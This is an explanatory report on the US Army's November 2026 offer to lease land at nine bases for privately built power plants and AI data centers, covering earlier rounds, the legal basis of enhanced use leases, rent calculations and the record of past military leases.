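# The US Army's offer of land on nine bases for private power plants and AI data centers

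## What the Army has offered and what is still undecided

On November 19, 2026, the US Army issued solicitation DACA27-1-27-0015900, a public request for proposals offering long leases on land at nine of its bases. Each winner would build, at its own expense, a power plant and, if the Army gets its preference, a commercial data center beside it. Private companies, public bodies and nonprofits may all bid, according to *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026) by J News Network, an Ohio outlet. The Army describes the land as "non-excess", which means it has no present use for the land but intends to keep it, so it can lease the land but is not selling it. As of December 6, 2026, the Army had chosen nobody under this solicitation, and the deadline for bids was six weeks away.

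The nine bases lie in nine states and have little in common beyond the spare land.

| Base | State | Kind of place |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Grass Army Depot | Kentucky | Ammunition depot |
| Tooele Army Depot | Utah | Ammunition depot |
| Sierra Army Depot | California | Depot that stores and repairs vehicles and other equipment |
| Pine Bluff Arsenal | Arkansas | Arsenal that makes and stores munitions and protective gear |
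| Fort Bragg | North Carolina | Troop base, home of airborne and special operations forces |
| Fort Hood | Texas | Troop base, home of armored forces |
| Joint Base Lewis-McChord | Washington | Troop base that the Army shares with the Air Force |
| Fort Rucker | Alabama | Training base for helicopter crews |
| Fort McCoy | Wisconsin | Training base, mainly for the Army Reserve and National Guard |

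The three depots and the arsenal are part of the military's industrial facilities. The U.S. Army counts 23 depots, arsenals and ammunition plants, and separately wants private investors to help modernize them. The other five bases house or train soldiers, and the largest have homes, schools and hospitals. This affects what a power plant on the site would have to keep running in a blackout.

### Power first, data center second

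The Army prefers proposals for a single campus with both a power plant and a data center. It will also consider proposals for a power plant alone, but not for a data center alone.

The most likely reason is the base's own electricity supply. The Army requires each plant to be able to restore power to its host base within an hour of a grid failure and maintain it for at least 14 days. A data center without a plant would not provide this backup power, and it would add another very large customer to the same local power lines.

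Under the rule, a power company can bid without a data center partner, but a data center company has to find a power partner or learn the power business itself. It's quite possible that the Army will sign leases at several bases and get everything it insisted on, but end up with no data centers.

Much of the press coverage has given the opposite impression. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026), in Futurism, mentioned the data centers in its headline but not the power plants. *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers* (Udinmwen, 2026), in TechRadar, added in its headline that providers must generate their own power. On December 6, Political Wire's *Pentagon Eyes Army Bases for New Data Centers* (2026) relayed a NewsNation report that the Defense Department "is eyeing plans to build" on the nine bases. "Eyeing" is about right, but "build" is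 wrong because private companies would build and own everything.

The Army is offering to lease land on nine bases, but nobody knows yet how many projects will result. Leaseholders would pay rent, in cash or in kind, and would have to restore the land before the lease ends. Wilkins quotes the key sentence of the notice: "Proposals for a data center-only will not be considered."

A winning bid would leave much undecided at first. In an earlier round, in March 2026, the Army picked the investment firm Carlyle for a project at Fort Bliss in Texas and the data center company CyrusOne for one at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The two firms won the right to negotiate exclusively with the Army, according to EconoTimes' *Army Opens Nine Sites to Power and Data Center Proposals* (2026), but did not yet have leases.

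### The calendar

Bidders have 60 days from the date on the solicitation:

- November 19, 2026: the Army dates the request for proposals.
- November 23: the notice appears on SAM.gov, the federal government's contracting site.
- November 30 to December 17: the Army runs site tours at the nine bases.
- January 6, 2027: questions are due. The Army may ignore later ones.
- January 18, 2027, 5 p.m. Eastern: proposals are due.

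That is a short time to design a power plant, price it and arrange financing, and a bidder who takes the last tour has only about a month left. The deadline falls on Martin Luther King Jr. Day, a federal holiday, which is one reason to confirm the date.

Agencies often amend a solicitation while it is open, and any amendment to this one would appear on SAM.gov. J News Network links to one SAM.gov page for the offer, while Wilkins and Newsweek's Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, link to another. SAM.gov gives each new version of a notice its own address, so the two pages may be an original and an update, but they could also be duplicate postings. J News Network and Cook agree on the nine bases, the power-first rule, the outage requirement and the January 18 deadline, so if the Army did change the notice, it probably didn't change any of those.

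The safest way to find the current terms is to search SAM.gov for the solicitation number, open the newest version and read its attachments too. The U.S. Army's *RFP for ENHANCED USE LEASE (“EUL”) OPPORTUNITY COMMERCIAL POWER GENERATION* (2026), its June call for power plants on other bases, came with a sample lease and separate files for individual bases. A change to one parcel could easily appear only in a file like that and not in the main notice.

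### What an AI data center is, and why it comes with a power plant

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that people use over a network, along with equipment to power, cool and connect the computers. An AI data center's computers mostly hold chips made for artificial intelligence. Developers use tens of thousands of these chips at once to train a model, often for weeks or months, and then use many more to answer people's questions.

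One cabinet of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system, which holds 72 AI chips, draws about 120 kilowatts, roughly what a hundred American homes use on average. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity, water, or both. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land* describes sites that can cover hundreds of acres and use large amounts of power and water. DefenseScoop reported that when the Army asked for data center proposals in January, it wanted bidders to account for water, sewers, electricity and telecommunications.

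Engineers measure demand on this scale in megawatts. A megawatt is a rate of electricity use, in the way that miles per hour is a rate of travel, and a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. CoStar, a company that covers commercial property, equates 100 megawatts with the needs of at least 100,000 households. This is a little generous. An average American home uses around 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, which comes to 1.2 kilowatts around the clock:

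100,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.2 kilowatts per home ≈ 83,000 homes

Either way, 100 megawatts is about what the homes in a city of 200,000 people use. It would run about 830 of those Nvidia cabinets, or 60,000 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling. A 100-megawatt site is no longer large for the industry. J News Network mentions a 10-gigawatt campus that the developer SB Energy has proposed in Pike County, Ohio. That is the average use of more than eight million homes, well above the number in Ohio.

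Unlike homes, which use most of their electricity at certain hours, a busy AI data center uses nearly the same amount at all hours, so its supply has to be steady as well as large. A utility may need years to build the lines and find the generation for such a customer, so developers have started building their own plants. The Air Force has its own leasing program and faces the same problem. The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* cites "utility capacity constraints" as a reason to let bidders build in phases, provided that the project reaches 100 megawatts in a reasonable time.

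Land is the other bottleneck, and CoStar sees federal leasing as a way around the shortage of sites and the slow local permitting that delay projects in established data center regions. A military base may therefore attract developers mostly because it has a large block of land and a single owner who wants the project.

### Who does what

The Army leases out the land, sets the conditions and picks the winners. In return it expects rent and a more secure electricity supply for the base. It does not expect to pay for construction. EconoTimes reports that the projects must be viable without an Army contribution. In the March round, the Army made a similar promise of "no upfront cost to taxpayers" in *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*. That promise covers the cost of building but leaves open what the Army might later spend on electricity or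 computing from the site, or on staff to supervise a large private project inside a military base.

The US Army Corps of Engineers, the Army's construction and real estate agency, handles much of the paperwork. Its district office in Louisville, Kentucky, issued the January notice, the U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), which lists a Corps employee as the contact for bidders. An enhanced use lease, the legal form of the deal, is a long lease of military land to an outside party that pays in cash or in kind.

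The developer does nearly everything else. It designs the project, raises the money and gets the permits. It then builds, owns, operates, guards and maintains the site, and takes it down at the end. It also carries the commercial risk. If the plant costs twice what it planned, or nobody wants to rent the computers, the developer and its lenders bear the loss first, though the base would still have a half-built or idle site on its land.

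The tenant is whoever uses the computers. A developer can be its own tenant, as when a cloud company builds for its own use. Often, though, a firm like CyrusOne constructs the building with its power and cooling, and a cloud company or AI developer rents the space and installs its own machines. The tenant's rent repays the loans, so a project without a committed tenant is hard to finance, even on good land. A bidder who proposes only a power plant has no such tenant but still needs a buyer for the electricity.

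The military could also be a tenant, or accept computing power as part of the rent. The Washington Times (2026) reported that under the March deals the Army would receive a dedicated portion of each data center's computing power in exchange for the lease. In the November round, the Army's first choice is campuses secure enough for Top Secret work and its second choice is very large commercial AI facilities, which would attract rather different tenants.

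### Still undecided

Most of what would let an outsider judge the offer will stay unknown until at least January 18, and some of it for much longer:

- Who will bid. There is clearly interest in doing business with the Army. Myers (2026), in *The Army wants to build a better data center*, reported for Defense One that an earlier call for industry ideas drew 200 proposals. But an idea costs far less to submit than a financed plan for a particular piece of land.
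- How big the plants and data centers would be. The reported terms include no minimum size. The Air Force's 100 megawatts is a rough guide to what the military has in mind, and it does not bind the Army.
- Who would use the computers, and how much of the capacity the military would take.
- What the Army would earn. Cook gives the length of the lease as 25 years with a possible extension, but the rent will depend on the bids and the negotiations after them.
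- Whether every base will draw a bid. Some of the land looks hard to use: the parcel at Blue Grass has no water supply, according to ServerNews' *ЦОД с боеприпасами* (2026), a Russian summary of a report by the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics. The June round is the closest precedent. The Army offered seven bases that time, as listed in the U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience*. In September it conditionally selected three developers for six installations, according to Patel (2026), in *Army Selects Three Developers for Commercial Power Projects at Six Installations*.

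## How the Strategic Capital Initiative led to the nine-base offer

The November solicitation combines offers of land for data centers and power plants, which the Army had been making separately. The Army started offering base land for data centers in January 2026, following a White House order of July 2025. In June 2026 it started offering land for power plants under the Strategic Capital Initiative, its program to have private investors pay for infrastructure and industrial projects it needs. The initiative therefore explains the power plants in the November offer better than it does the data centers.

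### The White House order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025, to get large AI data centers built faster. He told federal agencies to ease permitting and make federal land available. The order applies to data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work, and to what they depend on, including gas turbines, nuclear equipment and transmission lines. A supporting project can qualify in several ways, for example if its backers commit at least $500 million or if the defense secretary designates it. The policy therefore covered power plants on bases well before the Army required them.

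In his order, Trump gave the civilian agencies firmer instructions on land than he gave the military. The Interior and Energy departments have to offer sites. The defense secretary has to find sites and lease them by competition only "as and when the Secretary of Defense deems it necessary or desirable", and the leases should support the military's own energy, workforce and mission needs. The order sets no number of bases, acreage or deadline. It gave the Army a reason and political backing to lease land for data centers, but the Army chose the bases and the terms.

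Trump also revoked Executive Order 14141, which President Joe Biden had signed on January 14, 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*, which misdates the order to 2024, Biden had told the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land for advanced AI data centers running on renewable energy. Private data centers on federal land were therefore already official policy when Trump took office, and his bigger change was to their power supply. His list of energy sources has gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and anything else that can supply steady power on demand, but doesn't mention wind or solar. The Army hasn't followed that preference closely, since it accepted solar when it asked for power plants in June 2026.

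### The Energy Department and the Air Force went first

The Energy Department was looking for developers before the July order. In April 2025, its *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025) asked companies for ideas about putting data centers and power plants on 16 of the department's sites, with the aim of having them running by the end of 2027. In July 2026, 17 months before that target date, the department's nuclear weapons agency chose the engineering firm Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Marcellus Drilling News' *Potential 2 GW Gas-Fired Project Planned for SC Savannah River Site* (2026) describes a plan for a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of generation beside it, which would run on natural gas at first and later on advanced nuclear power.

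On October 15, 2025, three months before the Army's offer, the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Robins in Georgia and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. Roughly 2,000 of them were at Edwards. The Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* cited Trump's July order as one of two reasons for the offer and gave companies until November 14 to respond.

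The Air Force's offer was a simpler property deal than the Army's current one. It neither required nor promised military use of the computers, and it let bidders decide whether to include a power plant. If a developer proposed one, the base would get first claim on its electricity during a grid failure. The Army has since made that optional arrangement the main condition of its own offer.

The Air Force planned to approve its choices by January 12, 2026, but there is little sign that the offer produced a deal. CoStar's *Pentagon’s real estate mission*, an overview from the spring of 2026, reported that the two services were moving to lease land "so far in Texas, Utah and Alaska". None of the five October bases is in those states. The overview may have left out a deal, but it would probably have mentioned a developer for 2,000 acres at Edwards.

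Alaska was on the list because the Air Force had sought proposals again in April, this time for 4,700 acres at Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson Air Force Base and Clear Space Force Station. The Air Force wanted cash rent, while the Army preferred payment in kind. Proposals were due on June 29.

### January 2026: data centers at four Army bases

The Army's first round covered Fort Bliss, Dugway Proving Ground, Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that any resulting leases would be the first for data centers on Army bases. The spokesperson also said the offer supported Trump's order and "other administrative and Army senior leader priorities".

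The U.S. Army wrote in the notice that its objective was to "maximize the financial return" from land it wasn't using. Myers later reported that the Army also wanted the data centers to supply their own electricity. The Army now insists on keeping the base running in a blackout, but the notice included nothing about that.

The first deadline seems to have been far too short. A contract database shows that the U.S. Army posted the solicitation on January 13 with a closing date of January 22. The January 21 version lists February 23 as the due date for proposals, so the Army probably extended the deadline by about a month, one day before it expired.

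On March 26, a little over four weeks after bids closed, the U.S. Army announced that it had conditionally selected Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss and CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway. The Army did not mention Fort Hood or Fort Bragg in the announcement.

### The Strategic Capital Initiative

By then the Army had also started a much broader effort with a request for information, which asks companies for ideas and awards nothing. *U.S. Army RFI Seeks Industry Input and Partnerships to Accelerate Enterprise Modernization* (Emerson, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, dates the request to February 27. The U.S. Army's *Army Strategic Capital Initiatives* (2026), published on March 2, the following Monday, gives that day as the release date. Responses were due in early April.

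The Army has old depots, vulnerable power supplies and a long list of buildings to replace, and Emerson and colleagues write that it can't rely on Congress alone to pay for all that. It also has a great deal of fenced land and a steady need for things like ammunition, spare parts and electricity. It proposed using these to attract investors, in a bargain it called "value for value". Investors would get the use of secure land and, in some cases, a dependable customer, while the Army would get power supplies, factories and modern buildings without paying the whole construction bill.

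The Army sorted the ideas it wanted into six "pillars":

- Energy: independent power grids and energy storage on bases.
- The industrial base: upgrades to depots, arsenals and ammunition plants.
- Logistics: automation and other technology for moving and storing supplies.
- Manufacturing: AI, robotics and digital engineering in the Army's own production.
- Real estate: leases of non-excess land for projects such as data centers and industrial parks.
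- Critical minerals: exploration and processing on Army land.

Data centers are one example under one of the six. The U.S. Army's *Army launches flagship Strategic Capital Initiative with FedEx Dataworks* (August 2026) describes the project that the Army calls the initiative's flagship, in which a team led by FedEx's data business is to modernize the Army's domestic supply network. That project does not involve leasing land.

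The program can also be much more generous than the data center and power rounds. In a hypothetical example the U.S. Army wrote for bidders, an investor leases 400 acres at Blue Grass Army Depot and spends $70 million on a battery factory. The Army adds $30 million of public money and agrees to buy 30 percent of the batteries, and the investor pays its rent by having the depot's rail facilities modernized. In the January round, by contrast, the Army required data center projects to be viable without any commitment from it, "monetary or otherwise".

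Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told reporters on May 28 that the Army had narrowed the more than 200 responses to about 120 that it could carry out, with about 20 in various stages of execution. According to Myers, more than 95 percent came from companies the Army had never worked with. "Various stages" could mean almost anything from a first meeting to a signed contract, so the figure of 20 is better evidence of interest than of results.

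### Which came first

Myers counts data centers at four Army bases among the 120 viable ideas. These are the same four bases as in the January solicitation, and the idea can't have started with the responses to the Army's request for ideas. Bids for the data centers closed on February 23, four days before the Army issued that request, and the Army announced that it had selected Carlyle and CyrusOne about a week before the responses were due. Companies may well have proposed data centers again in their responses.

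The March announcement of the two developers supports this reading. The Army credited Trump's order and its own authority to lease land, but didn't mention the Strategic Capital Initiative, whose launch it had publicized three weeks earlier. By June, officials were discussing the data centers and the initiative together. Deputy Under Secretary David Fitzgerald speaks for both.

The initiative was partly a new name for things the Army was already doing. On January 20, 2026, the Army conditionally awarded HDUSA, a subsidiary of the Hanwha group, a lease of 1,065 acres at Pine Bluff Arsenal for a $1.3 billion plant to make explosives and propellants. The Army now gives that lease as an example on the initiative's web page, though it too came before the request for ideas.

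### June 2026: power plants at seven bases

There is better evidence that the power plants came from the initiative. In early June, Col. John Oliver, Fitzgerald's executive officer, told Myers that energy was probably the next thing to pursue "based on the RFIs we got back". His other reason was that the Army expected its bases to need more electricity.

The U.S. Army's *Army Solicitation for Long-Term Leases to Develop Commercial Power Generation Facilities* (2026) came out on June 15, with proposals due on June 29. It covered seven bases: Aberdeen Proving Ground and Fort Detrick in Maryland, Fort Drum and West Point in New York, Letterkenny and Tobyhanna depots in Pennsylvania, and Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey. The Army wanted plants that would normally sell electricity to the public grid and would supply the base when the grid failed. The plants could be solar, gas, geothermal or nuclear.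 The Army did not ask for data centers at any of the seven bases.

Two weeks is hardly enough time to plan a power station from scratch. The Army had announced in May that energy would come next, so a company paying attention had about a month's warning. A company that had sent in an energy idea in the spring was in a much better position, because the Army had told companies that it would build competitions around the best ideas it received and that whoever submitted such an idea "inherently holds a commanding advantage". The Army hasn't named a company whose response led to the November offer, but if there was one, it has probably been working on its bid for months.

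Developers bid despite the short deadline. Frontier Power USA (2026) announced on September 18 that the Army had selected it for Tobyhanna, where it plans to add generation and storage to the Pennsylvania grid. Five days later, Patel reported that the Army had conditionally selected three developers in total for six of the seven bases, and that their plans included nuclear power.

### The three rounds compared

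| | January 2026 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bases | Fort Hood, Fort Bragg, Fort Bliss, Dugway Proving Ground | West Point, Fort Drum, Fort Detrick, Aberdeen Proving Ground, Picatinny Arsenal, Letterkenny and Tobyhanna depots | Blue Grass, Tooele and Sierra depots, Pine Bluff Arsenal, Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Fort Rucker, Fort McCoy |
| What the Army wanted | Data centers | Power plants | Power plants, preferably with data centers |
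| Time to bid | About six weeks, apparently after an extension | Two weeks | 60 days |
| Outcome by December 6, 2026 | Developers chosen to negotiate at two of four bases | Developers chosen to negotiate at six of seven bases | Nobody chosen; bids due January 18, 2027 |

The Army found takers for power plants at a higher share of the bases than for data centers. With eleven bases in all, this could be chance, but location may explain it. The June bases are all in the mid-Atlantic states and New York, where an independent power plant can earn money by selling into a competitive wholesale market, without waiting for a technology company to sign a lease.

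Power would be harder to sell from some of the November bases. In North Carolina and Alabama, large utilities own most of the generation and face no competition for retail customers. A data center on the same campus would give a plant at Fort Bragg or Fort Rucker a big customer, if state rules allow the arrangement. This may be part of why the Army prefers the combination. Pairing a power plant with a data center also serves both the energy and real estate pillars of the initiative, and the Army's web page told companies that proposals serving several pillars would be the most competitive.

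Wilkins calls the November offer "apparently" part of the initiative, and the caution is reasonable. The initiative's "tranches" don't match the three rounds in the table. In May, the U.S. Army's *Army announces next phase of its strategic capital initiatives* (2026) put critical minerals and manufacturing in the first tranche and energy in the second. The June power round is therefore "tranche II", although the Army had already offered land that year for data centers in January and for mineral processing in May. The data centers belong to neither tranche, so a company looking for their terms won't find them under "tranche I", which includes plans to process lithium and rare earths.

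### Why Fort Bragg and Fort Hood are on offer again

Fort Bragg and Fort Hood are the only bases in both the January and November rounds. The Army gave no reason for the repeat in its announcements. CoStar found contracting documents from the spring showing that the Army was still evaluating both bases for data centers after March. Offering them again under a new solicitation suggests that the January competition ended without a developer at either base.

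The Army may not have received an acceptable bid. It had reserved the right to reject every proposal, and it filled the other two sites within weeks. Or it may have had acceptable bids but decided that it wanted backup power more than rent. Both unfilled sites are very large troop bases, and under the January terms they could have ended up with a data center and no better protection against a blackout. The change in the rules between January and November fits the second explanation slightly better, but weak bids could also have prompted it. The Army may also be offering different parcels this time; the maps attached to the two solicitations would show whether it is.

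A company that bid for either base in January already knows something about the site, but its old proposal, which covered only a data center, won't be enough.

The Army announced its choices 31 days after the January round closed and about 12 weeks after the June round closed. If it takes about as long after the November round closes on January 18, it would announce its selections between mid-February and mid-April 2027. The later end seems more likely because the Army has nine bases to consider and many of the bids will combine two kinds of project.

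## How a private company leases land on an Army base

The Army leases land for data centers and power plants under section 2667 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the same law the military uses for grazing, crops and cellphone towers. Most leases under it are small. *Defense Infrastructure* (2011), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, counted about 3,000 simple leases across the services. They brought in $20.8 million in fiscal 2010, or about $7,000 each. The services call the long, complicated ones "enhanced use leases." Congress didn't make these a separate class in section 2667, so the same basic rules apply to a multibillion-dollar campus as to grazing land.

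### Which land qualifies

The Army can lease out land that it controls, doesn't currently need, and hasn't declared "excess", meaning no longer needed at all. Land can be idle without being excess. GAO gives the example of an unused strip along the edge of a base that keeps military activities away from civilian ones.

GAO also found that the services rarely showed how they had decided whether land was excess. In five of the nine leases it studied in detail, the documents said the land wasn't excess without explaining why, and in the other four they didn't mention the question.

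The Army must choose its tenant by competition if the lease runs for more than a year or is worth more than $100,000, unless it finds that competition would not serve the public interest. A lease may run longer than five years only if the Army determines that the longer term would promote the national defense or be in the public interest. The Army must make this determination for every lease in the 2026 rounds.

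### Rent, in cash or in kind

The tenant must pay at least the fair market value of the lease, which is the value of using the land for the term, not the land's sale price. The Army determines that value. In the January and June rounds, it said it would have the land appraised and would accept payment in cash, work or both.

Cash from a lease goes into a special Treasury account. The Army can spend it only as Congress appropriates it, and at least half has to go to the base where the leased land is.

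Rent in kind avoids most of this. Instead of paying cash, the developer can repair buildings, put up new ones, supply utilities or maintain property. Congress added new and refurbished industrial equipment to the list in December 2024, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The Army can have the work done at any property it controls, so a developer leasing land at Fort McCoy could put up a building in another state as rent. Congress also exempted new buildings received as rent from the usual procedure for authorizing military construction.

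The Army prefers in-kind rent, which lets work start without waiting for an appropriation but is harder for outsiders to track than cash rent. At Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, a developer paid its rent into an account at a local credit union, and the Army used about $1.5 million of it to pay contractors. GAO concluded in 2011 that this rent counted as cash and that the Army had broken the law by keeping it out of the Treasury.

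An invented example gives a sense of the amounts. Suppose that a parcel covers 500 acres, that the Army's appraiser values it at $20,000 an acre, and that a fair yearly rent is 6 percent of the land's value:

500 acres × $20,000 = $10 million

$10 million × 6% = $600,000 a year

If the company paid the $600,000 annual rent in cash, at least $300,000 would be reserved for the host base. If it paid in work, it might repave about a mile of road each year. The Army could instead ask for a building at the start of the lease. With future payments discounted at 6 percent a year, 25 years of rent is worth about $7.7 million today, roughly the price of a small fire station. Fifty years of rent is worth only about $9.5 million because the later payments are discounted more heavily.

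These sums are small compared with the cost of the projects. Companies were expected to invest billions in each of the two data centers chosen in March, according to Bloomberg's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026). $600,000 a year is 0.03 percent of the cost of a $2 billion project.

The appraisal matters much more to the Army. If the appraiser valued the same parcel as a prime data center site, at $200,000 an acre, the rent would be $6 million a year. The lower rent would also be under $750,000 a year, the level above which *Real Property Transactions* in the U.S. Code requires the Army to report a lease to Congress's armed services committees.

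### Taxes and the right to take the land back

States and local governments generally can't tax federal land, but Congress lets them tax a tenant's interest in it. The amount they could collect depends on state law and the lease, for example on whether the assessor can count the tenant's buildings as well as its right to use the land. If Congress made the land itself taxable, the Army and the tenant would have to renegotiate the lease.

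The Army may indirectly pay some of that tax. GAO found leases at Picatinny and at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland that let the tenant subtract taxes on the leased property from its rent, so the base receives less rent when the tenant pays county tax.

The Army also has to keep the right to revoke a lease at any time, unless it determines that omitting this right would promote the national defense or be in the public interest. It usually omits this right when a developer has to borrow. Seven of the nine leases GAO studied left it out, and officials said banks wouldn't lend to a project that the government could end before the loan was repaid. The Army can still include a right to end the lease if the developer fails to meet its obligations.

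This is a real concession, because a base's needs can change a lot in 25 years. In June 2026, Representative John Garamendi of California proposed that the defense secretary certify a list of points before leasing military land for a data center. One point in *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (Garamendi, 2026) concerns a "kick out" clause, which would apply if the center endangered military readiness or harmed the area's energy supply, water supply or quality of life. Lenders would probably accept a clause limited to serious harm more readily than a right to revoke at will, though they would want to know who decides what counts as harm.

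### From bid to building

The order below follows the January and June rounds. Some of the middle steps can overlap.

1. **Proposal.** The company chooses a parcel, designs the project and explains how it will pay for it. It bears the whole cost of bidding, and the Army may reject every bid or cancel the competition.
2. **Conditional selection.** The Army picks a bidder. The company still has no right to the land.
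3. **Exclusive negotiation.** The Corps of Engineers negotiates for the Army. Each side pays for its own staff and lawyers, and the Army forgoes other offers for the parcel in the meantime.
4. **Business terms agreement.** The two sides agree on the main commercial terms before they sign a lease. The company is now spending more on design but can't yet build.
5. **Environmental review.** The Army has to study the project's effects before it commits the land. A long review costs the developer time and interest, and a bad result could mean a redesign or no project.
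6. **Signed lease.** The developer gets its rights to the land and has something to show a lender. The Army is now bound too, often for decades.
7. **Construction.** The developer and its lenders pay for overruns and delays. The base has to live with the building site.
8. **Operation.** The developer sells electricity or computing space and pays its rent. If customers leave, it bears the loss first, but the Army loses as well if its rent is a share of the revenue.
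9. **Removal and restoration.** The developer must return the land to its earlier condition before the lease expires. If it has gone bankrupt by then, the Army could be left with the cleanup.

The company that holds the lease when it ends has to restore the land, but by then it may own nothing except an aging power plant. The usual protection is a bond, or a fund that the developer pays into while the project still makes money. Published accounts of the November offer mention the duty to restore the land but no such fund, though the sample lease may require one.

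It is unclear how much of the lease a company can negotiate. In January the U.S. Army told bidders that "substantive lease terms and clauses are not subject to further negotiation" and attached samples of the lease and the business terms agreement. But in March it said its talks with Carlyle and CyrusOne would "finalize lease and other terms". The standard clauses probably stay fixed while the two sides settle the rent, boundaries, schedule and technical details.

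The Army had also reserved the right to ask a selected bidder for better rent, and to choose a bid that didn't offer the most. These terms give the Army nearly all the formal power, but it has less leverage once it has turned the other bidders away, because starting again would delay it by months.

### Twenty-five years or fifty

In January and June the Army offered 50-year leases and was willing to consider a renewal if the bidder proposed one. The November term is 25 years with a possible extension, according to a single news report by Cook. J News Network and the passages that Wilkins quotes only call the leases long-term, so a bidder should check the term in the solicitation before budgeting around it.

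If the 25-year figure is right, the Army has halved the lease term since June. That is at the short end for such leases, which GAO said often run for 25 to 50 years. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force offered terms of up to 50 years in its October 2025 round.

A shorter lease leaves fewer years in which to earn the money back. Suppose that a project costs $1 billion, takes four years to build and one to remove, and has to earn 8 percent a year on the investment. A 25-year lease leaves 20 years of operation, and a 50-year lease leaves 45. Ignoring interest during construction and the cost of removal, the project would need to earn this much each year after running costs:

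- 25-year lease: about $102 million
- 50-year lease: about $83 million

The shorter lease raises the required income by nearly a quarter. The developer would have to charge more for its electricity or computing space, accept a lower return, or offer the Army less.

The effect of the 25-year term depends on what the company builds. AI chips wear out or go out of date long before then, so the term makes little difference to them. A gas plant might still have useful years left when it has to come down. A nuclear reactor would be affected most, since US regulators initially license large reactors for 40 years and often extend the license. The Army has said it will consider advanced reactors, but a 25-year lease favors equipment that pays for itself sooner.

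The extension could solve much of this if the developer has a firm right to it on known terms, because a bank can then count those years. If the Army merely promises to consider an extension, a cautious bank will assume that the project ends in year 25. The rent for the extra years also matters, because resetting rent to market value can squeeze a project's cash flow, according to Stav Gaon, an analyst at the investment bank Academy Securities cited by CoStar. Gaon pointed to past cases of distress when leases expired or rents were reset, and said that in-kind rent makes a lease harder to value.

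A shorter lease benefits the Army by letting it take back the land or renegotiate a generation earlier. This matters more if the Army has given up its right to revoke the lease.

### Why backup power isn't the rent

Section 2667 allows a company to pay rent by supplying the base with power during a blackout. Its list of in-kind payments includes utility services, and in 2017 Congress added that these services must prioritize energy resilience when the commercial grid fails.

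The Army chose a different arrangement in June. In its announcement of that round, it made backup power "a mandatory condition of the lease" but not the main form of rent, so the developer owed a fair rent as well as the backup supply. The Army wanted the rent paid as work that improved the base, helped its mission or cut its costs.

The Army didn't explain why it keeps backup power separate from rent, but there are good reasons to do so. If backup power were one way to pay rent, a developer could offer cash instead and leave the base without it. Backup power is also very hard to price. The base might need it for only a few days in a decade, while the developer would have to pay for switches, controls and perhaps stored fuel from the start. A developer that set the price high enough could owe no rent at all. If the plant fails when the base needs it, the Army can also treat the failure as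 a breach of the lease, which is a stronger position than arguing over a missed payment.

The Army probably still pays for some of its backup power through lower rent. Bidders will allow for the extra cost when they decide how much to offer above the minimum, and an appraiser may put a lower value on a lease that comes with an expensive duty. The November round has the same kind of requirement, with a faster restart, but the published accounts don't make clear whether a bidder can claim any credit for it.

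### How earlier leases turned out

The military has been signing enhanced use leases for more than 20 years, with mixed results. GAO reviewed the 17 leases in place in 2010 and studied nine closely. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Outleasing and Enhanced Use Leases* (2019) discusses two of GAO's cases and adds a successful one in Hawaii.

| Lease | What the military expected | What happened |
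|---|---|---|
| Fort Sam Houston, Texas (Army, 2001) | $253 million over 50 years, from offices rented to companies | By 2010 the estimate was $198 million, nearly all of it a share of rent that the Army itself was paying |
| Joint Base Pearl Harbor-Hickam, Hawaii (Navy, 2004) | A shopping center, with a new Navy office building as rent | The developer built both; the Navy gained $17 million in property |
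| Kirtland Air Force Base, New Mexico (Air Force, 2005) | $2.7 million over 50 years | The tenant built nothing and paid nothing; the Air Force ended the lease in 2010 |
| Fort Bliss, Texas (Army, 2006) | Development of the leased land | The tenant made no progress; the Army ended the lease in 2010 |
| Picatinny Arsenal, New Jersey (Army, 2006) | About 250,000 square feet of space by May 2008 and $7.4 million by the end of 2010 | 27,500 square feet by July 2010 and $1.7 million by the end of that year |
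| Hill Air Force Base, Utah (Air Force, 2008) | $385 million over the lease, and at least seven buildings started by the end of 2010 | No commercial building started by August 2010 |

The services blamed the recession for most of the delays, and it clearly hurt. Hill partly recovered, and by 2019 its tenants included Boeing and Northrop Grumman. But after 11 years, the developer had built about 269,000 square feet, or 13 percent of the more than 2 million planned for the first phase.

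The recession doesn't fully explain why some leases fell short. Five of GAO's nine cases had gone roughly as planned, and in all five the tenant wanted the property for its own use. Counties needed a sewage plant and an airport terminal, and companies needed space to assemble fuel tanks, store cars and help build ships. In the three that fell short, at Fort Sam Houston, Picatinny and Hill, a developer planned to build or renovate buildings and then find someone to rent them. In the ninth case, at Aberdeen, the Army's plans were too vague for GAO to judge. Nine leases that GAO didn't pick at random can't prove much, but it makes sense that a lease would be more likely to go as planned when the tenant already has a use for the property.

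By that test, a cloud company that wants a data center for itself is a safer choice than a developer still looking for a tenant. Demand for AI computing is far stronger than demand for offices was in 2009, which should help. But the campuses offered in November will take years to build, so their developers will need that demand to last.

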